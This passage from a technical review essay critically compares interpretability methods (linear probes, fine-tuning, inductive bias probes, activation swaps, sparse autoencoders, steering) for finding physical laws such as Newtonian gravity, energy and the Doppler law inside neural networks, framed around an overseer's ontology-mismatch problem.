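Only the matrix exponential is exact. If ω = 1 and a mass starts at rest at x = 1, its true position after a time step of 1 is 0.54, and a Taylor expansion up to the cubic term gives 0.5. After a step of 3, the true position is −0.99, but the expansion gives −3.5. The training data included steps as long as a full cycle, so the approximate methods would often have been inaccurate.

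To decide which method a network uses, Kantamneni and colleagues proposed four criteria:

1. A probe can recover the method's intermediate from the activations.
2. Networks that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate explains most of the variation in some set of activations.
4. Researchers can replace those activations with ones computed from the intermediate and still get good predictions. If they alter the intermediate first, the predictions change to match.

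They developed these criteria on an easier task, predicting y = wx for an unknown w from examples. Even there, a network can get the right answer without computing w. Given x₁, y₁ and x₂, it can calculate either (y₁/x₁)·x₂, where the first factor is w, or (x₂/x₁)·y₁, which doesn't use w. Changing the stored w worked fully in only four of 25 networks and partly in another five. Some of the networks had stored w in squared form, and setting w to 0.5 in those produced outputs that fitted both 0.5 and −0.5.

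The spring results favoured the matrix exponential on every criterion.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a probe recovers the intermediate | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Variation in activations explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after replacement | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

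The two losing methods also scored fairly well. All three intermediates depend on the same ω and Δt, so a network that encodes one will partly encode the others. Kantamneni and colleagues checked this by constructing artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. The other two methods scored about as well on these as on the real networks, so their scores were probably by-products of the networks encoding the matrix exponential. Someone who had thought only of the Taylor expansion might have concluded from its score of 0.67 that the networks used that method.

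The name of the winning method should not carry much weight, though. The researchers contrast these numerical methods with the analytical solution that a physicist would write down, which they think a transformer is unlikely to use. For a frictionless spring, however, the entries of e^(AΔt) are the cosines and sines of that solution, and multiplying out the position gives

next x = x·cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω)·sin(ωΔt)

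Their evidence fits either description.

When Kantamneni and colleagues added friction, the scores fell sharply, and no method's intermediate explained more than 16% of the variation in the activations. They caution against generalising from the frictionless case. Their networks were also small, the data had no noise, and the experiments do not rule out that the networks use another method alongside the matrix exponential.

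### One function and 172 terms

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, gave their network, MASS, a much larger space of theories. Hamilton's H and Lagrange's L are both scalar functions, which assign a single number to each state. MASS learns a scalar function S of position x and velocity v, but has no fixed rule for deriving the motion from S. Its final layer predicts the acceleration as a sum of 172 candidate terms, each with a learned weight.

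S_x is the rate at which S changes with x, S_xv is the rate at which S_x changes with v, and so on. Each term is x, v, S_x or S_v, either alone or multiplied by one or two of six factors: S_xx, S_vv, S_xv and their inverses. That makes 4 + 6×4 + 6×6×4 = 172 terms.

Both textbook theories fit into this space. With a mass of 1, Hamilton's rule gives the acceleration a as −S_x. In Lagrange's, S_v changes over time at the rate S_x. Since S_v changes both because x changes (at the rate v) and because v changes (at the rate a),

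S_xv·v + S_vv·a = S_x

a = (S_x − S_xv·v)/S_vv

A plain oscillator can be described even more simply by a = −x, which needs only one of the 172 terms. The trained network predicted the motion accurately but used 42 significant terms, even though training penalised large weights. Most of these terms duplicated one another, which made the theory look more alien than it was. For example, if the network learns S = x² + v² + xv, then S_xx and S_vv both equal 2, so the terms S_xx·x, S_vv·S_xx·x and x/S_vv are 2x, 4x and x/2. The network can divide −x among such terms in infinitely many ways.

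Fu and colleagues removed some of the redundancy by training the same network on more physical systems: a pendulum, a gravitational problem and an oscillator obeying special relativity. Each system had a separate S, but they shared weights in the final layer. In one network they followed closely, the number of terms used for the plain oscillator fell from 20 to 6. After adding two invented systems, they repeated the training with 1,000 seeds, the random numbers that set a network's starting constants. The average number of significant terms kept falling but was still above six at the end.

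The researchers compared 50 networks with different seeds on each system to see whether the networks had learned the same theory. They reduced each network's term values to the single pattern that explained most of their variation, and found that these patterns were strongly correlated between networks. Their answer to the question in the title is yes, with caveats. But they note in an appendix that on the simpler systems this pattern is mainly the true acceleration. Any two networks that predict well will agree on the acceleration, whatever theory each uses, so the correlation is weak evidence that they share a theory.

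A different test compared S with the textbook Hamiltonian and Lagrangian. The researchers fitted S as a weighted sum of kinetic and potential energy and called a network Hamiltonian if the two weights had the same sign, and Lagrangian if they had opposite signs. On the oscillator and the pendulum, over 90% of the networks were Hamiltonian. From the gravitational problem onwards, more networks were Lagrangian than Hamiltonian.

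Fu and colleagues suggest that the Lagrangian remains as the only correct theory in this space, but that result is partly due to the choice of data. The networks received velocities, whereas Hamilton's equations need momenta, and for a relativistic oscillator momentum is not proportional to velocity. The researchers acknowledge that their coordinates prevent the Hamiltonian from achieving a low error, and that the shift is therefore "not extremely surprising". The coordinates don't explain why the shift began with the gravitational problem, where the mass is 1 and Hamilton's equations still work exactly. Many of the learned functions also lay near the border between the two classes, so the classes are not sharply separated.

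### Mapping the terms onto the Lagrangian

The signs describe S but not how the network gets from S to an acceleration. To examine that step, Fu and colleagues tried to translate the network's 172 terms into Lagrange's formula. They first used the learned S to calculate the formula's two parts for many states:

P = S_x/S_vv

Q = S_xv·v/S_vv

Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the contributions of the network's terms, each one a term's value times its weight. The fit looks for coefficients c and d such that

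c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c₁₇₂t₁₇₂ ≈ P

d₁t₁ + d₂t₂ + … + d₁₇₂t₁₇₂ ≈ Q

with c + d = 1 for every term. A term might go 70% to P and 30% to Q, for example. The condition prevents the fit from succeeding by dropping inconvenient terms, since it must allocate each contribution in full. For comparison, the researchers also fitted the terms to the Hamiltonian's single part, −S_x. These are the average R² scores for networks that had learned to predict accurately:

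| System | Lagrangian | Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic oscillator | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented system | 0.9835 | 0.8205 |
| Second invented system | 0.9306 | 0.8734 |
| Double pendulum | 0.9712 | 0.7317 |

The double pendulum gives the clearest result. The relativistic oscillator barely distinguishes between the theories, and its fit is trivial because its Q is zero. Every term therefore goes entirely to P, and the score shows only whether the network's total prediction equals P.

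Where Q is not zero, the Lagrangian may have an unfair advantage, because dividing the terms between two targets leaves 172 coefficients to adjust, while a single target under the same condition would leave none. This flexibility does not seem to be the whole explanation, since the fit typically failed on new data when the researchers replaced P and Q with two terms picked at random from the 172.

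This is a fairly convincing translation of an unfamiliar encoding into a known theory, at least for the double pendulum. It also shows how different the two can look, since nobody would have recognised Lagrange's formula from the largest weights.

### Where the candidates came from

Fu and colleagues conclude that there appears to be no third description of classical mechanics within their 172 terms. But they compared the networks with only two theories, and MASS could build its predictions only from x, v and the derivatives of one scalar function, so it could not have found a description that needed other ingredients. The other successful searches had similar limits. People supplied the parameters to compare with SciNet's stored numbers and the three methods to look for in the transformer. In the graph network, adding up the messages made forces the natural quantity to find, and adding up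 energies produced energies. The double pendulum video study built in much less, and its researchers could not name half of the variables.

If a list of candidates omits the correct one, a wrong candidate can score well enough to hide the omission. Had Kantamneni and colleagues left out the matrix exponential, the Taylor expansion would have come top or tied for top on all four criteria, and replacing the activations would still have beaten guessing in 44% of the networks. With friction, every candidate scored badly, which at least warns a researcher that something may be missing. Experimenters could use a physics rehearsal to measure how often such a warning appears, by deliberately leaving the correct law off the list and seeing whether the people reading the network notice or settle for the best wrong answer.

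Lists of laws known to humans would be more useful if capable models tend to converge on concepts like ours, as some theories predict. But even when the right law is on the list, whether we find it in a model may depend on how we read the model. Researchers have examined this problem in a transformer trained on planetary orbits.

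## Do different ways of reading one network agree on what it has learned?

Several groups have trained transformers to predict planetary orbits and then looked inside them for Newton's law of gravity. The law is not in dispute. The force between a planet and its star is

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers disagree about whether the networks contain this law, largely because they use different methods to look for it.

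### Good orbits, bad forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence listed the positions of a star and its planets at regular intervals, and the network had to predict the next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that keeps every planet where it is.

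Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses, long before Newton explained them with a force. To test whether the network had learned this force, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet. They used the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system and supplied the correct force at 1% of the points, which is at most about ten per orbit. If the network already represented what determines the force, these few examples should have been enough for it to predict the rest. Its predictions at the other points were poor.

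They then fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and ran symbolic regression on its predictions for other systems. They did this for five samples of 1,000 points and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three did not contain the distance.

A simple "oracle" with access to the true masses, positions and velocities served as a check. Given the same examples, it predicted each force from the two most similar ones. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information for a method with the true state to recover the law.

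Vafa and colleagues go further than the evidence supports when they conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five formulas describe the predictions of one fine-tuned network on points drawn from one test set. When no short formula fits those predictions well, symbolic regression may return a different poor fit each time. The result does show that the network's force predictions follow no simple law.

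### The inductive bias probe

A network might represent the state of a solar system well but still predict forces poorly, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when many fit the data. The probe fine-tunes many copies of a network on small invented tasks and examines how the copies generalise.

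One of their examples is a walker on a line of five positions. The network sees sequences of moves (left, right or stay) that start from position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right" lead to the same state, position 2. The researchers assign each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences. They repeat this 100 times with new random labels.

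Let φ(x) be the state that sequence x leads to, and m(x) the label that a fine-tuned copy predicts for it. The probe has two scores, averaged over all the copies:

Respecting state = probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′)

Distinguishing state = 1 − probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

The researchers rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that counted only moves to the right would tend to give the two sequences above different labels, so it would fail to respect state. A network that tracked only whether the walker was at an end of the line would treat positions 2, 3 and 4 alike, so it would fail to distinguish state.

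Neither score depends on how the network stores a position, because the definitions depend only on whether two states are the same. A reversible change of variables therefore leaves both scores unchanged. In the spring example, two histories that end with the same position x and velocity v also end with the same sum u and difference w. A linear probe's results, however, can depend on the choice of variables. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work on the board game Othello in which probes gave different results depending on whether researchers described the board in the standard way or relative to the player whose turn it was.

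This would be very useful for an overseer facing an ontology mismatch, but the version for orbits loses some of the advantage. Two orbits almost never have exactly the same state, so Vafa and colleagues had to test for similarity instead. They fine-tuned copies of the network on outputs that were linear functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then checked whether orbits that received similar predictions from an oracle also received similar ones from the network, and often they did not. But a function that is linear in position and velocity is not linear in other variables, such as energy and phase. A network that stored the state in those variables would have a harder function to learn from the same 100 examples, and could score badly even if it stored the full state.

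The scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. On Othello, the trained transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for respecting the state of the board and 0.62 for distinguishing it. An untrained transformer with random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet the trained network was far better at learning new tasks about the board. When judging which colour had more discs, for example, it reached 96% accuracy, against 75% for the untrained one. Across the five types of trained network that Vafa and colleagues compared, higher scores went with better performance on such tasks. But the scores ranked an untrained network first, so an overseer should be cautious about treating a single score as a measure of knowledge.

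The probe was more informative when the researchers proposed an alternative to the true state. They suspected that the Othello networks grouped boards with the same legal moves. Consistent with this, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not.

### Reading the network without changing it

Fine-tuning changes the network it is meant to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that this is why Vafa and colleagues found no law of gravity. Internò's team repeated the orbit experiment, but froze the trained network and fitted a linear probe to its activations. They tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data and compared it with other methods.

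| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the input positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Small nonlinear network on frozen activations | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The comparison with the input positions matters most because it shows that the trained network had done some of the computation of the force that a linear probe could not have done from the positions alone. After full fine-tuning, however, the predicted forces for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true ones, so they mostly pointed away from the Sun.

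Internò and colleagues attribute the collapse to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. They argue that the network discarded speed and radius, which vary along an orbit, in favour of shortcuts that worked for this data. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlation with speed or radius fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass was unaffected. They call this erasure, though a drop of that size suggests damage rather than complete loss.

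A single stellar mass can't explain all of the original result either. Vafa and colleagues' test of force strength used thousands of systems with stars of different masses, and its formulas were still nonsense.

The comparison was also uneven. The frozen probe had 10,000 training examples, while the original force test used a few labelled points on each of eight orbits. Internò and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tried rates up to 0.0005 and did best with 0.0002. A higher learning rate makes each training step larger, and larger steps are more likely to damage what a network has learned. A fairer test would give both methods the same labels and tune each separately.

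The evidence for an inverse-square law is weaker than the correlation of 0.91 suggests. Symbolic regression on the frozen probe's output produced three formulas of increasing complexity. The simplest was

F ≈ 1/(1/r + 1.16)

which gives a force that grows with distance. The best was 0.1/r² plus a sine term that Internò and colleagues treat as noise, and it lacked the product of the two masses. High correlations can also hide errors of scale: for Uranus, the correlation was about 0.8 but the average error was about 70%. The frozen network therefore contained a good deal of linearly readable information about the force, but these results do not establish that it contained Newton's law.

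### Ellipses or forces

A third group, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), asked what else an accurate network might have learned. In *From Kepler to Newton*, they changed three things about the training.

The first change Liu and colleagues made was to give their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own list of numbers, initially random, so their network had to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that, in the published network, the best linear map from these lists to actual positions had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. They argue that a network with such a poor map cannot calculate distances reliably, let alone forces, although they concede that a better map might be stored in a nonlinear form.

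This made long forecasts unstable because small errors built up until the planet fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed the problem, because the network learned to correct for errors.

Finally, they varied how many past positions the network could use. They fitted linear probes for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse: the lengths of its two axes and a vector that gives its direction and elongation. These are the approximate R² scores:

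| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long history, a network can fit an ellipse to the past and continue the curve. With only two positions it has to rely on something closer to Newton's method. If a is the planet's acceleration and Δt the time between observations, then for short steps

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a·Δt²

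The first two terms are a weighted sum of the inputs. To be accurate, the network also has to compute the third term, which is proportional to the force. Longer histories gave better forecasts, so a developer who cared only about prediction would have chosen the ellipses.

Rearranging the same formula reveals a weakness in the probing evidence:

a ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position)/Δt²

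The right-hand side is also a weighted sum, so if a network's activations contain the previous, current and predicted positions, a linear probe can recover the force from them, whatever method the network used to make its prediction. For a circular orbit with a radius and true acceleration of 1, the formula gives 0.997 with Liu and colleagues' time step of 0.2. A network that simply continued the circle could therefore pass a test for Newtonian forces, so a high score for force does not prove that the network calculates forces. The networks with a long history did not pass this easily, perhaps because they did not keep all three positions precisely enough in one place.

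The two groups that used linear probes also judged similar scores differently. Liu and colleagues treat an R² of about 0.9 as a sign that the force is only partly represented. Internò and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.91 as a success, although that corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83. Internò and colleagues describe the two papers as complementary, with ordinary training yielding an approximate version of the physics and Liu and colleagues' constraints making it exact. This is a reasonable reading of the numbers, but it leaves out that ellipse parameters fitted the long-history network much better than the force did. Nobody would have known this without probing for those parameters.

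In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a post about the work, Liu concludes that world models are not unique. People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and several internal theories may work equally well when a network has only one narrow task. More varied tasks would distinguish these theories, since continuing ellipses does not help predict chaotic motion.

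### What could mislead each method?

Each method answers a slightly different question and depends on different assumptions. In the table below, a false positive means concluding that a network has learned a quantity or state when it has not, and a false negative means missing one that it has learned.

| Method | Main assumption | Cause of a false positive | Cause of a false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
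| Linear probe on frozen activations | The network stores the quantity in a linear form | The probe assembles the quantity from other stored values | The network stores it in a nonlinear form |
| Fine-tuning on the quantity | A few examples reveal existing knowledge without adding or destroying any | The examples teach the network something new | The examples are too few, or training damages the network |
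| Inductive bias probe | A network that has learned the state will use it to generalise | The network's architecture already favours the right groupings | The network stores the state but finds an easier rule for the invented tasks |
| Symbolic regression on predictions | A short formula in the chosen variables describes them | A flexible formula fits by chance | Errors in the predictions hide the law |

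Internò and colleagues found a clear false positive for fine-tuning in a simulated supernova. None of their four networks could forecast the explosion well, and linear probes on the frozen activations failed to recover its internal energy, with an average error of about 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, with a correlation of 0.71, but the network had evidently learned about the energy from the fine-tuning labels. Fine-tuning did not mislead in a simulation of turbulent gas that the original network forecast well, where it gave a correlation of 0.81, almost the same as the frozen probe's 0.83.

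False negatives are easier to demonstrate with the direction of the force than with its strength. Gravity pulls a planet straight towards its star, and the positions of both are in the input, so a network that forecasts orbits almost certainly has the information. Yet Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, found that a similar transformer predicted the direction badly after fine-tuning on 25 labelled points per orbit. The cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle, averaged 0.29 over five training runs.

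They also trained versions of the network to report each planet's angular momentum while learning to forecast. This cut the average forecasting error by 84%, but the cosine stayed at 0.29. So a network's accuracy at predicting orbits is a poor guide to how well it will learn forces from a few examples.

Language models provide another likely false negative. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them. The prompt described the orbit but did not say that the ten values were forces. The models mostly filled in the missing force values badly, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from their answers. The models were trained on a great deal of physics and could surely have stated the law, so they failed because they did not recognise that it applied, not because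 they lacked the concept.

### What if nobody knows the law?

Some of this disagreement would remain even if every experiment were flawless. A network can contain enough information to work out a force but not use that information when it learns a new task. A frozen probe would then succeed and fine-tuning would fail, and both results would be correct. The vault's owner wants to know what the predictor represents about the diamond now, and a frozen probe comes closer to measuring that. Someone adapting a model to a new task might care more about how it generalises after further training.

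According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa hopes that good results where the truth is known will justify trusting a model more where it isn't. The same reasoning applies to the methods for reading models. On orbits, where the truth is known, researchers can measure how often each method gives a wrong reading. But when they apply a method elsewhere, they have to keep the whole procedure the same, including the number of labels, the learning rate and the score that counts as a success, since the orbit results may depend on all of these.

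An overseer can run some useful checks without knowing the hidden truth. They can fit the same probe to the raw observations and to an untrained network to see how much the trained network adds. They can also compare the answers with the quality of the forecasts. In the supernova test, an overseer could have seen that the original networks forecast badly, which was a reason to distrust a fine-tuned version that suddenly gave good answers about the energy.

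Labels are a harder problem, because the frozen probe for force needed thousands of correct forces, and nobody could supply these for a quantity that people have no concept of. The inductive bias probe seems to need less, because the overseer only has to say which situations are the same. But the overseer cannot do this in the vault example, because they cannot tell videos of the diamond from videos of the perfect picture.

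None of these methods can show whether the network uses a force when it predicts the next position. To find out, researchers have to alter what the network stores, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with their small transformers.

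## Does a model use the physical quantities that can be read out of it?

A linear probe can show that a network's activations encode a quantity, but not that this encoding affects the network's output. The vault's predictor knows where the diamond is only if its activations encode the location and that encoding affects its output.

The effect on the output matters because training doesn't reward keeping a quantity accurate if the predictions don't depend on it. Suppose a probe finds a number that tracks the diamond's location in every case people can check, but the predictor doesn't use it. The number may be a by-product of something else, and in a new kind of theft it could be wrong without making the predicted video any worse.

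To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers can change the stored value and see whether the predictions change as the law requires. For example, with the spring whose camera sticks at 1, masses with energies of 0.5 and 2 can give the same reading now, but a moment later the first reads 0.5 and the second still reads 1. An experimenter can run the predictor on the first mass, overwrite the stored energy with 2 and look at the forecast. If the forecast rises from 0.5 to 1, the predictor is using the number as an energy. If it stays at 0.5, either the predictor doesn't use the number or the network has a second copy that the experimenter missed. Any other result is hard to interpret, because overwriting the value may have put the network into a state that it never reaches on its own.

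### Readable but idle

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, ran this kind of test on quantities that stay constant over time, such as energy. They first fitted a linear probe, which gives a direction û in the space of activations. They then took two states, a target s and a donor s′, and replaced the target's component along û with the donor's:

new activations = h(s) + û(û·h(s′) − û·h(s))

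Here h(s) is the list of activations for s, and û has length 1, so the dot product with û gives the component along û. They ran the rest of the network for one step and recorded how the output changed. Their measure, τ, is the correlation, over many pairs of donor and target, between the change in output and the difference in energy. It is near 1 if the output follows the donor's energy.

For a network trained to predict a pendulum's next state, the probe recovered the energy perfectly, but τ was −0.01. Liao and Cao then froze the network and trained a new output layer to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends on its energy. With this layer, the same swap gave a τ of 0.97. Other systems showed a similar pattern.

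| System | Quantity | Probe R² | τ, next state | τ, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Particle pulled towards a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Poseidon-B, a pretrained model with 158 million parameters, on fluid flow | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The pendulum network receives the angle and velocity as input, which determine the next state, so it doesn't need the energy. But a predictor with a stuck camera does need it, so the result may not apply to hidden quantities.

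Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective determines whether a model uses a quantity. Changing the head supports only the narrower claim that a new head can be trained to use the energy, since the original network stayed frozen and its own predictions still did not use it. A reporter in the ELK problem can be this kind of head, so it could answer correctly from a quantity that the predictor never uses.

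A τ near zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the researchers measured the change along one coordinate of the prediction. If that coordinate is the pendulum's velocity, extra energy makes it more positive on a swing to the right and more negative on a swing to the left, so real effects could cancel out. The network may also hold redundant copies of a quantity that the intervention leaves unchanged. With a head trained on the energy, τ fell from 0.70 in a network 16 neurons wide to 0.19 in one 64 wide, probably because the wider network stored the energy in more places. Liao and Cao partly addressed this problem by overwriting up to 16 directions at once in the pendulum network, but this still had no more effect than random changes.

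The test can give false positives too. The total momentum of two equal masses is proportional to the sum of their velocities, and the network outputs those velocities. Changing the momentum can therefore alter the output for purely algebraic reasons, so Liao and Cao set such cases aside.

The paper also compares twelve networks on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe recovered the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve, yet six of them failed on unfamiliar data, with an accuracy of 0.14 against 1.00 for the rest. A score based on the swap test separated the two groups, at −0.13 for the networks that failed and 0.66 for the others. Such a score would be very useful to an overseer, but the result needs replication. The paper describes the score as the τ for a relevant head minus the τ for the network's own output, so a high value should mean that the network stores the quantity without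 using it, but in this experiment the high values belong to the networks said to use it.

### The Doppler law in a radar model

A stricter test requires a law that fixes how much the output should change. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, used the Doppler law. When a person walks towards a radar at speed v, the frequency of the reflected signal shifts by

f = 2v/λ

where λ is the radar's wavelength. Sideways motion has no effect. The network they studied is a small transformer that receives the positions of 53 markers on a moving person and predicts the spectrum a radar would record. Its training data contain neither v nor f. According to the same researchers' earlier paper, *What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?* (2026), the radar operates at 5.8 GHz. That makes the wavelength about 5.2 cm, so a speed of one metre per second shifts the frequency by about 39 Hz.

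The researchers altered recorded movements by multiplying each marker's speed towards or away from the radar by a factor α, without changing its sideways motion. Under the law, the average shift in the predicted spectrum should also be multiplied by α. They tested values from −1.16 to 1.16, which keep the motion within the speeds the radar can resolve. The network scored 0.988, where 1 is a perfect match with the law.

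So far this tests only behaviour. To see which parts of the network were responsible, the researchers ran it on the original movement while copying in some activations from a run on the altered movement. Copying nine of the network's 18 components preserved 91% of the score, while copying the other nine left the predicted shift almost unchanged.

The transformer's temporal attention heads are components that combine information from different moments in the input, which is necessary for computing velocity from positions. Just before these heads, a linear probe for velocity had an R² of only 0.019. No single head in the group of nine components exceeded 0.213, but together the heads reached 0.761. The researchers then tested two parts of each head's work separately. Copying only the pattern of which moments to combine gave a score of about 0.64, while copying only the information being combined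 gave about −0.32. They suggest that the network compares positions over short time gaps for fast movements and over longer gaps for slow ones.

They also tested whether sideways motion affects the predicted shift, which the law rules out. After removing all motion towards or away from the radar, they scaled the sideways motion, and the prediction hardly changed.

This is good evidence that the network follows the Doppler law within the tested range and that these components carry the response. It does not show that the velocity found by the probe drives the prediction, because Chen and colleagues did not overwrite that velocity alone. The activations they copied contained everything the components had computed about the altered movement. Outside the tested range, the network departed from the law, and they could not tell whether the radar's limits or unfamiliar data caused this. They also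 supplied the law themselves, and note that their method does not address how to choose or discover one.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder lets researchers look for quantities without naming them first. It is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a long, learned dictionary:

activations ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ + b

Each w is a fixed direction, called a feature, and its coefficient a measures how active the feature is. Training makes the sum close to the original activations while keeping most coefficients at or near zero. Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept, even if the original network spreads that concept over many neurons. Training needs no labels, but somebody still has to work out what the features mean.

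This can work well on small networks. *PhysSAE* (Patil, R A and Honnavar, 2026) applied it to networks that each solve a single equation, such as the heat equation. Some features had correlations of up to 0.95 with known physical quantities calculated independently of the networks. Removing the best-matching features changed the solution in a more concentrated region than removing components found by two standard statistical methods. But the dictionaries differed considerably between training runs, so an overseer should not assume that a dictionary lists the network's own concepts.

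A weather model is a harder test. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on GraphCast, a DeepMind forecasting network with 36.7 million parameters. One feature was active around tropical cyclones in all the major ocean basins. It detected cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

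They then changed this feature's activity by up to 50% in either direction during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. The storm became stronger with more activity and weaker with less. Around a hurricane's eye, the inward push from the pressure difference should roughly balance the forces associated with the circling wind. This balance held for moderate changes, so the feature affected more than the wind speed. At the largest increase, the storm grew in an unphysical way.

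Changing the feature affected the forecast in a fairly coherent way, but it is less clear that the feature contains a full concept of a cyclone. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that the rest of the network may have repaired the fields after the change. They also found the feature by comparing all 4,096 features with maps on which people had marked cyclones, and no such maps would exist for an unfamiliar concept.

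### One model for many kinds of physics

Walrus is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 19 kinds of simulation, from ordinary fluids to plasmas. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in its activations that correspond to physical concepts. They subtracted the average activations for smooth flows from the average for flows with vortices. They then added the resulting direction to Walrus's activations, or subtracted it, while the model was forecasting other flows.

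Subtracting the vortex direction removed two vortices from a simulation, and adding it created vortices in a smooth flow. Similar directions changed how strongly a fluid mixed and how fast events unfolded. The vortex direction also affected other systems. In a compressible gas, it produced more rotation, especially along shock fronts, where vortices are expected. In a chemical reaction that contains no fluid vortices, it turned moving spots into spirals.

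These interventions show that Walrus's output responds to the directions, and the transfer suggests that some directions are not specific to one system. But they don't show that Walrus uses the vortex direction when it predicts an ordinary vortex, because a direction may produce an effect that the network normally produces in another way. Fear and colleagues ask whether Walrus still simulates valid physics after the change or only makes the output look more like a vortex. Some results suggest the latter. In one version of the experiment, subtracting the direction should have flattened the pressure field but inverted it. Forcing vortices into flows that were far from forming them also distorted the pressure and velocity so much that they were no longer physical. Unlike the radar study, this one had no law that fixed how large each change should be.

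A sparse autoencoder gave much less clear results for the same model. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) extracted 22,528 features from a middle layer and compared them with enstrophy, a measure of the total amount of swirling in a flow. They used simulations of fluid layers sliding past each other, a system included in Walrus's training data. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over time. However, more than 2,000 candidate features, about 10% of the total, exceeded 0.30, the threshold they had set by shuffling the enstrophy values.

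The threshold was probably too low. Enstrophy changes gradually during a simulation, so anything else that drifts steadily will correlate with it, whereas shuffled values have no drift.

Maps of the features' activity were not much help either. Early on, the same features were active in similar places in two simulations, but this similarity faded as the flow developed. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald do not know whether the problem comes from Walrus, the autoencoder or the choice of layer. They made no interventions, so their study cannot show which features Walrus uses, though it does show how hard it would be to choose which ones to test.

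The two Walrus studies are compatible. Fear's team chose a visible contrast and looked for a direction that controlled it, while Rosenfeld and Sonnewald tried to interpret whatever a layer contained. An overseer facing an ontology mismatch is in a position closer to Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's.

### Larger models and features without names

Video generators are larger still, and nobody trained them specifically on physics. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) examined three with 5 to 14 billion parameters, using simulated videos of moving balls. Linear probes recovered speed, direction, momentum and the strength of gravity, but the researchers managed to control only the direction in which a ball rolled. Their best probes for the other quantities used averages over many activations, and adding the resulting vectors uniformly to those activations did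 not work.

Reading accuracy in familiar scenes was also a poor guide to which model had the most robust representation. Open-Sora matched the other two models on five of six quantities in familiar scenes with little noise. But when the researchers changed the background, object or camera angle, its median R² was 0.295, compared with 0.876 and 0.905 for the others. Rolling direction was also hardest to control in Open-Sora.

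Knowing where a quantity is easiest to read may not help much in finding where to intervene. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones. In one 30-layer video generator, the probes worked best around layer 22, but adding noise to layers 3 to 5 reduced the physical plausibility of new videos most. This is partly expected, because noise added to an early layer affects every later one.

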